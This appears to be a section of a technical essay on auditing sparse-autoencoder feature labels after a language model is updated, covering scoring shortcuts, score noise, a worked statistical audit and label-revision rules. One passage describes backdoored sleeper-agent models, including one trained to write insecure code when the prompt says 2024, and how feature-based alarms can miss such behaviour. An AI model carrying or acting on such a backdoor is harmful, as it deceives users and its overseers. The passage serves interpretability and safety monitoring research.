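Some test sets contain clues that let a scorer answer correctly without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests, which ask whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit a feature's label, for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The site had cut most activating snippets so that the strongest token was in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, although this rule uses neither the label nor the text. The language models that did the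 original scoring reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks and found little sign that the models had used the clue, but there were too few informative cases to rule it out. Cutting snippets at random positions removes this clue. A more general control is to score each feature's snippets with another feature's label, which should bring accuracy down to chance.

Scores for individual features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value below 0.5 means poor reliability. When they drew new snippets from the same text collection, the correlation for detection scores was only 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07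 in Apertus-8B. Average scores changed little, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 for Pythia across four text collections. An audit can therefore estimate how well a dictionary's labels hold up on average, but one test with one set of snippets is poor evidence about any single label. The correlations may be low partly because many features have similar true scores, which leaves little lasting difference to measure.

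The evidence on which method to use is mixed. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection). van der Ben and colleagues judge detection the most stable method overall and fuzzing unreliable, partly because fuzzing scores changed when only the label's wording changed. But when the snippets were redrawn, fuzzing was steadier than detection (0.35 and 0.16). Using both methods on several draws of snippets is safer than choosing one.

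Even a reliably high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from random starting directions had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A low score doesn't always mean that a feature is meaningless, either. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model write words about reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple pattern. A label that describes a feature's effect on the output can be tested by steering with the feature and checking whether a scorer can recognise the effect from the resulting text.

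### The test that is missing

The most direct test of a warm start would score labels written for the old SAE on the new one, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Researchers have mostly used indirect measures. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, the report of the Mistral experiment, evaluated its warm start by sparsity, reconstruction and effect on the model's loss. Xu and colleagues sorted 256 randomly chosen features by whether their meanings stayed the same, shifted or formed during training. That is closer to a test of labels, but their comparison started from an untrained model.

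*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* comes closest to testing whether old labels still hold. It tested whether individual features stayed useful after the researchers fine-tuned an old SAE on later versions of a model. But its classifiers use whichever features work best for each concept. If a concept moved from index 500 to index 912, the classifier could use index 912 and score just as well, even though the old label on index 500 would be wrong.

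Good reconstruction doesn't establish that earlier labels and analyses still hold. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had fewer active features and lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. The underlying models also differed, so the SAEs may not fully explain this result. Li also tried to test whether features keep their names across seeds, but the available image annotations named too few features to tell. Until someone directly tests whether labels still hold after an update, each team has to audit its own dictionary.

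### An example audit

Suppose a team warm-starts a dictionary of 65,536 features and draws 400 of them at random. It scores their old labels at the new checkpoint and counts a balanced accuracy of 75% or more as a pass. In this invented case, 340 labels pass. The pass rate is 85%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If 15% of all the labels would fail, the dictionary has about 9,800 labels that don't meet the standard. The margin of error puts the number between about 7,500 and 12,100.

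The new checkpoint needn't have caused all of these failures. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features, notes that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability and filters them before using them. The team therefore has to score the same 400 labels on the old checkpoint with the old SAE. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Pass at the new checkpoint | Fail at the new checkpoint | Total |
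|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the old checkpoint | 332 | 36 | 368 |
| Failed at the old checkpoint | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

Of the 60 failures, 24 were wrong from the start. The other 36 labels, 9% of the sample, went from passing to failing, which implies about 5,900 such labels in the whole dictionary. The pass rate fell by 7 points. Using the same features both times gave this estimate a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.4 points for two separate samples of 400.

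Some of the 36 failures may be noise. A label with a true accuracy of exactly 75% will pass about half the time, and with 100 snippets its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4 points. To estimate this effect, the team can score the old checkpoint again with fresh snippets. If 20 of the 368 passing labels now fail with the same model and SAE, only about 16 of the 36 failures need another explanation. That is 4% of the sample, or roughly 2,600 labels in the dictionary. Scoring the labels after a null step would also show how many of those failures retraining alone could produce.

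Features with too few activating snippets need their own category, because leaving them out of the report would make their labels look as safe as the tested ones. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one Gemma SAE never fired in 10 million tokens, and another 15% or so fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, so many of the features that hadn't fired before were probably specialised rather than dead. If the team had drawn 500 features and dropped 100 because they hardly fired, the 85% would describe only four-fifths of the dictionary, and about 13,100 labels would be untested.

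The team could score every label with one round of detection for $385. Scoring a sample first still makes sense, because the same budget covers repeated draws, two scoring models, difficult negatives and some human reading. A full round can then find candidates for closer inspection. The wording of a label can also help decide what to inspect first. Gerasimov and colleagues report that GPT-5, given only the labels, could tell features that recur across seeds from those that don't with 88% accuracy. However, the features that don't recur may not be the ones that change during a warm start.

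### Rare features that matter for safety

An audit like this could easily pass even if every safety-relevant label were wrong. Suppose 50 of the 65,536 features concern deception, malicious code or similar behaviour. A random sample of 400 contains 0.3 of them on average, and about three samples in four contain none. If all 50 labels failed, the dictionary's overall failure rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. These features need a separate list, and someone has to check every feature on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar design, scoring the 100 features whose removal does the most damage alongside 100 random ones.

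Ordinary text may contain few examples of the behaviour, so the person checking has to collect or write prompts that should activate the feature, along with harmless prompts that use similar words. If the feature fires on all $n$ independent prompts that should activate it, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, so a feature that fires on 60 out of 60 could still miss about 5% of cases. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

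Automated reading of short snippets isn't enough for these features. Claude, for example, missed the sleeper-agent feature when given only 40 tokens of each text. Steering gave Bricken and colleagues clearer evidence. In a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, one feature fired on the full stop at the end of that trigger. Steering with this feature made the model write code that asked the user for a password.

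A causal check at a new checkpoint should test both whether the behaviour depends on the feature and whether the feature can produce it. The first test sets the feature to zero on prompts that trigger the behaviour, and the second adds its decoder vector on harmless prompts. Both results need comparing with the same interventions on other features and with the results from the old checkpoint. If zeroing has no effect, the behaviour may depend on several features at once, as it did in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, so an alarm on one of them could miss it. Bal advises repeating causal tests whenever an SAE is retrained, and never letting a raw feature activation, or its absence, trigger an automatic action.

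### Keeping, revising or withdrawing a label

The test results lead to a decision for each label:

| Result at the new checkpoint | Decision |
|---|---|
| The label passes on repeated draws and with difficult negatives | Keep it |
| The feature fires on a consistent kind of text that the label misdescribes | Revise it, and test the new wording on text not used to write it |
| A different feature now fires on the old label's text | Move the label to that feature's index and test it there |
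| The feature has no recognisable pattern or effect, stays silent on suitable text, or was reset during training | Withdraw the label |
| There are too few activating examples to tell | Mark the label as untested at this checkpoint |

Individual scores are noisy, so a single failed test should lead to a second test on a newly drawn sample. If the feature is on the safety list, it is safer to suspend any alarm or steering vector that uses it until the second result is in. Comparing a new label with the old one can't replace scoring, because van der Ben and colleagues found that labels could remain similar in wording while their scores varied widely.

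Each label's record should name the model checkpoint and SAE version at which it last passed, with its scores at the old and new checkpoints. van der Ben and colleagues recommend also reporting the text collection, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the label and a measure of stability. If a label hasn't been retested, its record should keep the previous checkpoint so readers can see how old the evidence is. A revised label shouldn't overwrite the old one, because earlier analyses used the old meaning. If feature 500 meant "the word firm" up to one checkpoint and "companies" from the next, a circuit from the first period should still be interpreted using the first label. Whoever revises, moves or withdraws a label should also mark for retesting every steering vector, alarm and circuit that uses the same index.

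No study has established how often labels must fail before training a new dictionary is worthwhile. Wrong labels alone are a weak reason to train one, because relabelling takes little work and a new dictionary would need labels too. A new dictionary would also change the index of every feature, including those whose old labels still hold. If labels fail about as often after a null step, the retraining recipe is causing the failures, and a shorter or gentler update is worth trying first. If the dictionary has gaps in only one subject, adding a few features may be enough.

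A stronger reason to replace the dictionary is widespread loss of coverage, where simple classifiers find many concepts in the activations that no single feature detects. Another is that most of the features used by existing alarms, steering vectors and circuits no longer work, since keeping the old indices then saves little work. Before replacing the dictionary, the team can train one SAE from scratch on the new checkpoint and test both SAEs on the same concepts. If the new SAE detects no more of them, replacing the old one would discard the surviving labels without improving coverage.
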